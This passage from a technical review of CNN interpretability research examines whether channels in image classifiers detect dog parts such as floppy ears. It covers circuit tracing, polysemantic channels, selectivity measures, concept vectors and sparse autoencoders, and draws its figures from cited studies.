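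Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether a channel that responds to two kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, detects some visual property that both share and that people overlook. The channel they studied, in a version of AlexNet, responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines, and it computes the two responses by largely separate means. They removed as many connections as they could while preserving the response to terriers, then did the same for cylinders. If a shared property explained both responses, either set of surviving connections should have preserved both. Instead, as they removed connections to preserve the terrier response, the channel lost its response to cylinders much sooner than its response to terriers, and the reverse happened when they pruned for cylinders. The two sets of connections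 overlapped in the first layer, which detects simple edges and spots, and diverged after it. When the team instead split the mixed photographs at random into two halves, both halves led to nearly the same connections, so the pruning procedure itself did not cause the separation.

### Splitting one channel into two

Two features that reach a channel through different connections should be separable. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated such features in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They first looked for channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the attribution for the class score on over 75% of the class's training photographs.

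Such a channel isn't necessarily polysemantic, since an ear detector could matter to many breeds. For each of the two classes, Hesse's team therefore calculated how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes to the activation of the channel in question, using activation times gradient as in the Labrador case. This gives two lists of contributions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the team compared them by cosine similarity:

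$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they have little in common. A channel was counted as polysemantic if its value was below 0.5.

They then replaced it with three copies. The first copy loses the connections that matter mainly for the second class, and the second copy loses those that matter mainly for the first. Connections that belong clearly to neither class remain in both copies, so the network subtracts a third copy containing only these connections to avoid counting them twice. The rest of the network receives the original activation and produces the same outputs as before.

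Channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responds to clocks about as strongly as the original did and hardly at all to cauliflowers, and the other does the opposite. Across all the polysemantic channels in the layer, the copy meant for a class averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on photographs of that class, and the other copy averaged −9% or −21%.

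The method requires classes, handles two concepts at a time, and uses thresholds that Hesse and colleagues picked by hand. Because it starts from classes, it would miss a floppy-ear channel that also responds to crumpled blankets, unless blankets affected the score of some class. It would also leave unchanged a channel that responds to ears in Labradors and to soft brown fur in beagles if the contributions from the preceding layer were similar enough. The team set this threshold so that channels shared by several dog breeds would count as having one meaning.

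### Tracing circuits automatically

Olah's group found the dog-head circuit by inspecting channels and weights by hand, so it is unclear how much they missed. Hamblin and colleagues object that a diagram of a few connections ignores all the others leading into the same channel, so someone has to show that those few preserve the channel's behaviour. Their pruning method measures how well they do. One AlexNet channel depended on 12,864 earlier grids of weights, but 13 of them were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the channel's original ones. The reduced circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot in the middle right of its window, although the channel's optimized image had suggested something far more complex.

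More recent methods trace circuits through a whole network. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) begin with the channels that respond to a given photograph more strongly than to 99% of others. They set one of these channels to zero and record which channels in the next layer lose the most activation. They keep a connection if the loss is unusually large and the two channels share enough of the photographs that activate them most, then repeat from each new channel. To test the circuits, they removed all the circuits' channels and, for comparison, equal numbers of channels chosen at random or from outside the circuits. The table gives the average class score over 100 ImageNet photographs.

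| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside circuits removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The scores clearly depend on the traced channels. But the comparison somewhat favors the circuits, because they start from strongly active channels, and setting those to zero removes more activation than setting the same number of random channels to zero. The comparison also tests the circuits as a group and doesn't test whether the names people give them are accurate.

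In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog breed, as a soccer ball. Removing a circuit whose top photographs resembled soccer balls raised the schipperke score. Doubling the activations in another circuit, whose top photographs showed black objects, also raised it, so the evidence for the breed in this case seems to have been colour rather than an ear or a snout.

The circuit found by automatic tracing can change when researchers swap a few of the photographs used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search on 1,000 random subsets of a class's photographs and keep only the channels selected in more than 95% of them. For "African crocodile", this keeps a channel for teeth and drops one for birds, which presumably appear in some of the crocodile photographs. Across 100 classes, they measured how often a ResNet-101 still gave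 the right label when only the circuit's channels were active. The best figure rose from 83% to 95%, and the circuits shrank from 70% of the channels to 34%.

Both figures are higher than the full network's 78%, which is a reason for caution about the measure. It uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that made the network answer "African crocodile" to every photograph would score 100%. Stability doesn't prove relevance either. The guarantee at these settings covers a change of only one photograph, and the selection would keep a background that appears in nearly all pictures of a breed as easily as it keeps the breed's ears.

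### Do other networks have the same circuits?

*Zoom In* proposes that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but calls its own evidence for this anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in AlexNet, VGG19, a ResNet and InceptionV1. These are simple features from early layers. Ears and heads are harder to match across networks, because a channel for fur texture in one network and a channel for dogs' bodies in another could have highly correlated activations without detecting the same thing. Olah and colleagues would consider the evidence convincing if features matched over several layers and the weights between them matched too. They think studying circuits would still be worthwhile without such matches, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important networks.

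Later work supports parts of the proposal and shows that small, traceable circuits also exist outside InceptionV1. Hamblin's team pruned the connections behind 60 channels in each of four kinds of network and found that keeping a small share of them usually preserved a channel's responses well. Kwon's team traced circuits in the four networks above and in transformers, a newer design that doesn't rely on convolution. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searches for class circuits in vision transformers by swapping in activations from altered images that lack the object.

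The closest thing to a replication of the dog-head circuit comes from the same network, InceptionV1. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked at learned combinations of channels instead of single channels. He found combinations in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed into a combination in mixed4c for animals' faces, which feeds into combinations in mixed4d for fluffy white dog fur and for dogs' legs. The two directions merge in the same layer as in *Zoom In*, which makes it less likely that Olah's group saw a pattern in the weights that wasn't there. But this is one illustrated circuit in a short paper, and none of these studies looked for the mirrored pathways in a second network.

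## How often single channels match labelled body parts

Olah's group found the floppy-ear channels and the dog-head circuit by looking for clear examples, so these findings don't show how common such channels are. Estimating that requires scoring every channel in a layer against photographs with labelled parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this with PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined parts of animals, vehicles and other objects pixel by pixel. The team merged labels that differ only in position, such as a car's front and back wheels, and dropped parts that were tiny or had ten examples or fewer. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object.

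Their main network was a version of AlexNet that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and then retrained to locate 20 kinds of object, with all dogs in one class. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the other networks in this section, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, date from 2014. The experiments date from 2016 and 2017, so the counts may not hold for newer designs.

### Turning a channel into a detector

To compare a channel's activation map with the labelled parts, Gonzalez-Garcia's team treated every local peak in the map, however weak, as a detection and used its activation as the score. Each peak has a receptive field, the region of the photograph that can influence it. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this region is a square that covers most of the object, so it needs trimming before it can match an ear.

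A channel's receptive field is also larger than the part of the photograph that affects its activation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the photographs that activated a channel most, covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of an AlexNet-style network trained on ImageNet, the region that affected the activation averaged about 70 pixels across, compared with 195 for the receptive field.

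Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore fitted a correction for every pairing of channel and part. It predicts a box from a list $\gamma$ of eleven numbers, namely the two coordinates $(c_x, c_y)$ of the receptive field's centre and the nine activations at and around the peak:

$$x' = c_x + d_x(\gamma), \quad y' = c_y + d_y(\gamma), \quad w' = d_w(\gamma), \quad h' = d_h(\gamma)$$

$(x', y')$ is the centre of the predicted box, $w'$ and $h'$ are its width and height, and each $d$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\gamma$. The team chose the weights to bring the predicted boxes as close as possible to the labelled ones, with strong activations counting for more. A channel that always responds just below an ear can still count as an ear detector, because the correction moves the box up and shrinks it.

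After removing duplicate boxes, the team counted a detection as correct if its intersection-over-union with a labelled part was at least 0.4. They calculated average precision on a scale from 0 to 100 and, for each part, used the best channel in the last convolutional layer. The mean average precision over the 105 parts was 19.0 with the correction and 6.1 without it.

The correction can raise scores so much that a channel looks like a detector for a large part when it isn't one. In the team's tables, the best first-layer channel scores 30.2 for dogs' torsos and 48.7 for horses' torsos, although first-layer channels respond only to simple patterns such as edges and colours. Without the correction, first-layer channels score zero on such parts. The team cropped each photograph to the object before showing it to the network, and a torso usually fills much of the crop, so the fitted boxes probably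 account for most of the torso scores. Small parts are less affected. For dogs' ears, the best first-layer channel scores only 2.0.

One channel may also detect only some versions of a part, so the team looked for combinations. A combination's detections are simply all the detections of its members. The aim is to find the set $S$ of channels that maximizes

$$\text{AP}\Big(\bigcup_{c \in S} D_c\Big)$$

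where AP is average precision and $D_c$ is the set of channel $c$'s detections. With 256 channels there are $2^{256}$ possible sets, far too many to try, so the team used a genetic algorithm. This starts with 200 random sets of about five channels each and scores them all. It then favours the better sets, swaps members between pairs of them, adds or drops a few channels at random, and repeats the process for 100 rounds.

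In the last layer, the combinations raised the mean from 19.0 to 24.2. Taking the same number of individually best channels instead gave 18.8, slightly worse than one channel alone. The best channels often detected the same version of a part, so extra ones mainly added false detections. Of the channels the algorithm picked, 57% were not among the individually best ones.

### Dogs' heads, but not their ears

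Gonzalez-Garcia's team counted a part as detected if the best combination in the last layer scored above 30. By this standard, AlexNet had detectors for 34 of the 105 parts. An earlier version of the paper also found 34, but from a list of 123 parts, so the proportion depends partly on the choice of labels. The team call the result modest because they had made the test easy. Besides fitting the boxes and choosing the combinations, they ignored the background and scored the channels on photographs the network had seen in training.

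Most failures came from false detections rather than missed parts. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination found more than half of the labelled examples, but many of these combinations also responded to many other things. A part's average size had a correlation of 0.7 with its score, but wheels and people's heads scored well even where they were small.

The table below gives the paper's separate figures for dogs, measured as average precision in the last convolutional layer of three networks. Two are versions of AlexNet, one the retrained network described above and the other the ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has to distinguish about 120 dog breeds. The third is a version of VGG16 retrained to locate objects.

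| Dog part | AlexNet retrained to locate objects, best channel | Same network, best combination | AlexNet classifier, best combination | VGG16, best combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 48.4 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| Torso | 38.8 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Muzzle | 25.7 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 36.6 |
| Leg | 9.4 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 23.4 |
| Ear | 8.4 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Nose | 7.9 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
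| Neck | 4.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Paw | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Tail | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

Heads, torsos and muzzles pass the threshold of 30 in all three networks, although the torso scores depend heavily on the fitted boxes. Ears score only about half the threshold. PASCAL-Part has a single label for all dogs' ears, so a perfect detector for floppy ears would lose points for missing upright ones. This could help explain why the best single channel scores low, but not why the combination does, because the algorithm could join a channel for floppy ears with one for upright ears.

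The classifier scores no better for ears than the network retrained to treat all dogs as one class. The classifier evidently didn't need an ear detector that passes this test to tell breeds apart. However, the retrained network also started as an ImageNet classifier, so the comparison shows only that retraining without breed distinctions didn't lower its ear score.

Looking only at the last layer may also miss detectors for small parts. In VGG16, which has five groups of layers, the best channel for dogs' eyes scores 16.2 at the end of the third group but 0.5 at the end of the fifth. The best channel for paws scores 17.3 at the end of the fourth group and 4.0 at the end of the fifth. A combination of channels for cats' ears scores 25.9 in the fourth group and 16.2 in the fifth. None of these scores passes the threshold, but the pattern fits the Labrador case, in which Olah's team found the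 floppy-ear channels in the middle of GoogLeNet.

The training task also affects the scores. Averaged over all parts, the best combinations scored 24.2 in the network retrained to locate objects, 23.2 in the classifier and 18.1 in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as beaches. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network seems to learn parts only as much as its task requires.

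### What people recognise in a channel

Comparing channels with labels can identify detectors only for labelled parts. PASCAL-Part has no label for a car's door handle, for example, so a channel that responded only to door handles would not match any label. Gonzalez-Garcia's team therefore asked two expert annotators what the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to. For each channel and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that object that activated the channel most, with the active regions highlighted. If at least seven regions showed the same thing, the annotator named it and classed it as a part, background or something else. Both annotators judged one of the kinds of object, and they gave the same type of answer 79% of the time.

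On average, 7% of the channels, or about 18, matched a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% matched background such as grass, and 10% matched other things, mostly colours and textures. This last group also included pieces of parts. For example, one channel responded to the area between a dog's eyes and nose. The annotators found no consistent theme for the other 78% of the channels.

The share of AlexNet's channels that match a part of at least one kind of object could be much higher than 7%. A wheel detector has nothing to respond to in photographs of dogs, so it would look inconsistent there and count as a part detector only for vehicles. However, the same channel can match different parts in different objects. One responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. The team suggest that these may share some property that people don't notice. The channel could also be polysemantic,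 like the one Hamblin's team found to respond to terriers and metal cylinders.

The annotators found channels for 59 of the 105 labelled parts, compared with 34 when matches were measured by average precision. They also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as animals' bellies and backs. Much of the difference between the two counts comes from the number of photographs. An annotator saw only the ten strongest responses for each object, while average precision counts every labelled example and every false detection, and requires the box to be in roughly the right place. The team think this may be why earlier researchers, who looked at a few strong responses, had the impression that channels generally correspond to parts.

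In 2014, Zhou and colleagues obtained a much higher figure by asking a broader question. They showed online workers the 60 images that activated each channel most, and asked them to name a common theme of any kind, such as "blue" or "car", and mark the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. The 60% figure isn't comparable with the 7% above, because the themes included simple colours and lines, and the images were not limited to one kind of object. The workers also sorted the themes into types, and the network trained on ImageNet had more channels for object parts than an identical network trained on scenes. The share of these channels was largest around the fourth of its five convolutional layers.

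The same paper explains why even a perfect count of labelled parts could be misleading. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth partly because these have different functions and names. Those reasons don't apply to a network, and since a face's features always appear in much the same arrangement, many other divisions could work equally well for recognition. A detector for the area between a dog's eyes and nose would fail a test based on labelled noses, but it might be just as useful to the network.

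### Channels and parts that affect recognition

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested how much the classifier depends on each channel. They ablated each of the 256 channels in turn and measured how far the score for the correct class fell, averaged over all photographs of that class. They counted a channel as important for a class if this average drop was more than two standard deviations, measured across the 256 channels. About nine channels per class qualified.

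The small number of important channels partly reflects the rule used to pick them. If all 256 effects were normally distributed random noise around zero, about six channels would still pass. A more convincing test removed channels in groups. Removing all of a class's important channels together lowered its average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing all the others, about 247 channels, lowered it by only 28.8. The two drops add up to more than the original score, which is possible because later layers combine channels nonlinearly.

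The annotators had matched 40% of the important channels to a part, compared with 7% of all channels. Only 18% of the important channels had no theme that they recognised. The channels that most affect a class score are therefore much more likely than others to detect something that people call a part. This may explain why part detectors had seemed so common, if researchers tended to look at the channels that mattered most. But the test concerns the choice between dogs and other kinds of object, so a channel could be important for "dog" and contribute equally to every breed.

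The team also tested the parts themselves, independently of any channel, by blacking out one labelled part at a time and measuring how far the object's score fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. Torsos were important for horses and cows but less so for cats and dogs. The team suggest this may be because photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body, and because dogs' torsos vary greatly with breed and size, while horses' torsos look much alike.

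Parts that mattered more in this test also tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65. The team take this as evidence that the network learns detectors mainly for useful parts. Part size complicates the argument because it correlates with both detector quality and the drop in score, at 0.87 for the latter. Blacking out a larger part removes more of the object, whatever the part is. The method also leaves the part's outline visible, so the network may still recognise a dog partly from the shape of its blacked-out floppy ear.

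### A looser test of overlap

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares channels with a far larger set of concepts. It uses Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images in which people have marked the pixels of over a thousand objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. The method finds the region of a channel's map where the channel responds strongly. It then calculates the intersection-over-union of that region and the region marked for each concept, counting pixels instead of comparing boxes.

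A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its result for that concept is above 0.04. This is a tenth of the threshold that Gonzalez-Garcia's team used, although theirs applies to fitted boxes and this one to unadjusted regions. Two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their area. If an ear covers 100 pixels and a channel responds across a region of 2,500 pixels that includes the ear, the result is $100/2500$, or 0.04. Such a channel might be responding to the whole head. The low threshold is understandable, because a late layer's map is coarse and parts are small. But a "detector" in this sense is only a channel that overlaps the concept more than an unrelated channel would be expected to, and it may also respond to many other things.

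The rule can produce many detectors for one concept. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) lists the channels that Network Dissection identified as bus detectors in three networks. There are 25 in one layer of a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, in the block directly after the one with the floppy-ear channels. A GoogLeNet trained on scenes has 17 in the same block, and a VGG16 trained on scenes has seven. Buses are whole objects, and they are easier to check than ears because ImageNet has three bus classes.

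Gale's team ran 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through these networks, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs showed buses. For each supposed bus detector, they counted the buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the best of the 25 channels had 58 buses and eight had almost none. One of those eight was the channel with the highest overlap score, 0.11. Its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other photographs, but something other than buses activates it most strongly.

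### Measures that disagree

Gale's team suspected that researchers disagreed about detectors partly because they measured different things, so the team applied several selectivity measures to the same parts of AlexNet. They used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and examined 233 channels in the last convolutional layer and nearly 5,000 units in the next two layers, fc6 and fc7. The units in fc6 and fc7 combine information from the whole image and have no positions.

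One measure, which they call precision, follows the approach of Zhou's team. It takes the 60 photographs that activate a unit most and finds the largest share that belongs to one class. Another compares averages:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average activation for photographs of class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is the average for all other photographs. CCMAS stands for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. It is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only photographs of class $A$ activate the unit.

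The two measures can give opposite results. The table shows the highest-scoring channels and units in each layer on each measure. For this comparison, the team calculated precision from the top 100 photographs.

| Layer | Channel or unit | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last convolutional | 78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Last convolutional | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6 | 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
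| fc7 | 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7 | 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across all channels and units, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.38. A class can have a high CCMAS even if it is nearly absent from a unit's strongest responses. Most photographs don't activate the unit at all, and these zeros lower the average for the other classes, so a class with moderate activations can stand out. The highest-scoring class may also score only slightly above another. One fc7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest responses was the orangutan.

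Precision has the opposite weakness, since it measures only the top of the ranking. Gale's clearest example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of its 60 strongest responses, 59 are to monarch butterflies, so a gallery of them would make the unit look like an almost perfect butterfly detector. But those 59 are fewer than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the full set of photographs. The other monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 don't activate it at all. Sixty photographs are less than one in ten thousand of the total, so even an accurate gallery shows very little about how a unit usually behaves.

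Gale and colleagues used two stricter tests. The first measures the share of a class's photographs that activate a unit more strongly than any photograph from another class. The highest score in the network was 8%, for unit 255 in fc7 on monarchs. A perfect detector would score 100%, and the team found none. The second test, informedness, adds the share of the class above a threshold to the share of other photographs below it and subtracts 1, using whichever threshold gives the highest result. The top score was 0.91, again for monarchs. Even so, most of the photographs above that threshold showed something else. Gale's team put the share at more than 99%, though the counts they give imply about 98% at most.

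The collection has about 580 other photographs for every monarch, so 99.8% of photographs chosen at random would show something else. If 98% of the photographs above the threshold also show something else, monarchs are still roughly ten times as common there as in the whole collection. The unit's response therefore carries a good deal of information about monarchs, even though it is poor evidence that a particular photograph shows one.

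Gale's team tested for whole classes, not parts, and counted a response as a false alarm if the photograph belonged to a different class. A perfect floppy-ear detector would fail this test. It would respond to beagles and basset hounds as well as Labradors, so most of its responses would be false alarms for any single breed. The results are strong evidence against detectors for whole classes in AlexNet's hidden layers, but they don't rule out detectors for parts that many classes share. The low scores that Gonzalez-Garcia's team found for ears are more relevant to part detectors.

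Gale's team also asked people to interpret optimized images for AlexNet's channels and units. A second network made the images look realistic, an aid that Olah's team had avoided. Each participant viewed 51 or 52 panels, each with 100 images for one channel or unit, and said whether the images in each panel had a concrete object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of channels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units. Everyone found channel 183 meaningful, and participants labelled it "dogs". The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for the class "monitor". The question excluded textures and shapes, so the 4.3% doesn't include every channel with a recognisable pattern.

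### Useful without being reliable

Gale's team accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable test would be whether it responds strongly to most examples of a category and to fewer examples of anything else. Their best units fall well short of this. But they agree that the butterfly unit responds to some feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, which a classifier can put to good use.

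An invented example shows how. Suppose a channel responds to 60% of Labrador photographs and 6% of all others, and that each of 1,000 classes is equally common. Before the channel's activation is known, the odds that a photograph shows a Labrador are 1 to 999. A response multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.60}{0.06} \approx \frac{1}{100}$$

The class score is a sum over many channels, so a channel can help identify Labradors without being reliable alone. About 99% of the photographs that activate the channel show something other than a Labrador. If three such channels activated together and their errors were independent, the odds of a Labrador would be about even, and a few more channels would make a Labrador much more likely than not. The errors of real channels often coincide, so the gain would be smaller.

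This is a good argument that weak ear channels help a network recognise dogs. It is less helpful for explaining the network's decision about one photograph, because the channel may have responded to something other than an ear. Checking this requires looking at where in the photograph the channel was active and, ideally, changing what is there.

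## Part features found in combinations of channels

Several weak channels can carry a clearer signal together than any of them does alone, so a network might detect ears well even if none of its channels does. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea when they pooled the detections of several channels. Pooling can find more ears, but it can't remove a false alarm. A weighted sum can do both:

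$$f(x,y) = \sum_c v_c\, a_c(x,y)$$

The weights $v_c$ can be negative. Suppose one channel responds at 4 to both ears and blankets, and another responds at 4 to blankets only. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4 for an ear and 0 for a blanket, although neither channel is an ear detector. Researchers call such a combination a feature. They also call it a direction, because its weights form a vector in a space with one axis per channel.

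### Combinations learned from labels

The most direct way to find the weights is to learn them from labelled examples. Net2Vec, introduced by Fong and Vedaldi in 2018, does this with Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection. For each concept, it combines the channels' maps into one predicted region and adjusts the weights until the prediction fits the region that people marked. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several channels, that many channels contributed to several concepts, and that the weighted combinations matched the labels better than the best single channel. Since a combination can give all but one channel a weight of zero, it should do at least as well as any single channel on the training photographs, so the gain is meaningful only on new photographs.

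Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues went a step further in the same year and related such a combination to a class score. A user collects photographs of a concept, such as floppy ears, and a set of random photographs. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the activations of one layer. Its weights, which point from the random photographs towards the ears, form the concept activation vector $v_C$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $I$ is

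$$S_{C,k}(I) = v_C \cdot \nabla_a z_k(I)$$

where $\nabla_a z_k$ is the list of rates at which the class score rises with each activation in the layer. If the vector is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the rates for "Labrador retriever" are $(0.5, 0.2, -0.1)$, the sensitivity is $0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52$. A small step towards "floppy ears" would therefore raise the Labrador score. If the rates for "golden retriever" are $(0.6, 0.1, 0)$, the same step raises that score by slightly more, at 0.54, so it does nothing to favour the Labrador over the golden retriever.

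For a whole class, Kim's team report the share of photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. This share depends only on the sign, so a concept that raises the score only slightly on every Labrador photograph still gets the maximum of 100%. Almost any two sets of pictures give some vector, so the team also repeat the procedure with many sets of random photographs and use a statistical test to screen out results that could be due to chance. The test doesn't show whether the vector is named correctly, since a classifier trained on photographs of floppy ears may have learned "dog's head" instead.

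### Clusters of activations

*Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), published three years before these methods, describes a search for combinations that didn't use part labels. The researchers ran VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, on photographs of six kinds of vehicle. At each position, they recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer as a vector and scaled it to length one. They then grouped similar vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method, and called each group a visual concept. Many of the groups contained image patches that looked very similar, such as car wheels or windows.

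To use a group as a detector, Wang's team measured how far a new list of activations $p$ lies from the group's centre $m$. Because $p$ has length one,

$$\lVert p - m \rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert m \rVert^2 - 2\, m \cdot p$$

and only the last term varies from position to position. Ranking positions by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of the scaled activations, with the centre as the weights.

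The team compared the best single channel, the best cluster, and a linear classifier trained on labelled patches as detectors for points that people had marked on the vehicles, such as wheels and headlights. The classifier is also a weighted combination of channels. The table gives the mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Object | Best single channel | Best cluster | Combination learned from labels |
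|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Motorbike | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bus | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Aeroplane | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the six vehicles, the single channels scored 0.34, the clusters 0.42 and the learned combinations 0.57. The layer evidently contains a good deal of information about parts that no single channel isolates, and clustering recovers about a third of the difference between the single channels and the learned combinations. The clusters did not always score higher than the single channels; for one of the aeroplane points, the best cluster scored 0.21 and the best channel 0.41.

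These scores are not comparable with the ones for dogs' ears in PASCAL-Part, because Wang's team accepted any detection whose centre fell within 56 pixels of the marked point, in pictures scaled to 224 pixels on the shorter side, and made a separate set of clusters for each kind of vehicle. Many clusters responded to two to four similar-looking parts, or to backgrounds such as sky or railway tracks, rather than to a single part. The study included no animals, whose parts bend and vary more than wheels do.

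### Factorization and named concepts

Clustering assigns each position to one group, but a patch of a dog's head may contain an ear and some fur. Factorization allows such mixtures. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), Fel and colleagues point out that both methods solve one problem under different restrictions:

$$\min_{U,V} \lVert A - U V^{\top} \rVert^2$$

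Each row of $A$ lists the activations for one patch, each column of $V$ is a feature, and $U$ records how much of each feature a patch contains. In k-means, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In non-negative factorization, which produced the six groups in the Labrador image, $U$ and $V$ can contain any non-negative numbers.

The demonstration page *Golden retriever (207)* presents ten concepts found with this approach for one breed, each with an optimized image and ten cropped photographs that strongly activate it. A concept counts as important if it is the most important one for at least ten photographs, and only two of the ten qualify. The page also reports six similarities between these concepts and concepts of other classes. It doesn't name the concepts, so viewers have to judge whether the crops have an ear, a coat or something else in common.

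CRAFT computes a fixed set of such features for a class and adds a way to rank them. It varies the amounts of all the features at random and estimates how much of the resulting variation in the class score is due to each one. When a feature seems to mix several things, CRAFT can split it by factorizing the activations of an earlier layer.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared CRAFT with three related methods in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, using the convolutional classifier ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes. They measured how much the classifier's performance recovers when the top concepts are inserted and how much it drops when they are removed, with higher scores better on both measures. CRAFT scored 0.918 for insertion and 0.808 for removal. FACE, which fits its concepts partly to the classifier's predictions, scored 0.952 and 0.939. The 2020 factorization method scored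 0.907 and 0.545, which suggests that concepts can be nearly as good as CRAFT's at restoring a decision but much less necessary to it.

Akash's team designed the fourth method to solve the naming problem. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, estimates where in each photograph the concepts appear. The team use these estimates as a fixed $U$ and learn only $V$, so every feature has a name from the start. The method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for removal.

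A name attached in this way is only as accurate as CLIP's estimate. If CLIP gives high values for "pointy ears" over the whole head, the method will learn a feature for heads and label it "pointy ears". The percentages beside the names measure how much each concept contributes to rebuilding the activations, so 20% beside "pointy ears" would not mean that the ears supplied 20% of the class score.

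### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder goes further and learns thousands of features at once, usually for all classes together. It is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, which stays unchanged. Researchers adopted it partly because of superposition, which lets a layer store more features than it has channels. An encoder turns the list of activations $a$ at one position into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original list from it:

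$$z = \max(0,\, W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} (a_c - \hat a_c)^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|$$

for $n$ channels and $m$ features. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes feature activation, which pushes most features to zero at any one position. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations.

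Suppose a layer has two channels and an autoencoder has three features. In the decoder, "ear" adds $(1, 0)$ to the channels, "fur" adds $(0, 1)$ and "head" adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. If one patch of a photograph has the activations $(3, 4)$, the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly as 3 of "ear" plus 4 of "fur", or as 5 of "head". With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is $0.01 \times 7/3 \approx 0.023$ for the first description and $0.01 \times 5/3 \approx 0.017$ for the second, so training favours "head". The objective doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the patch, so this is true even if the class scores treat the two channels quite differently.

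### Dog features in general-purpose networks

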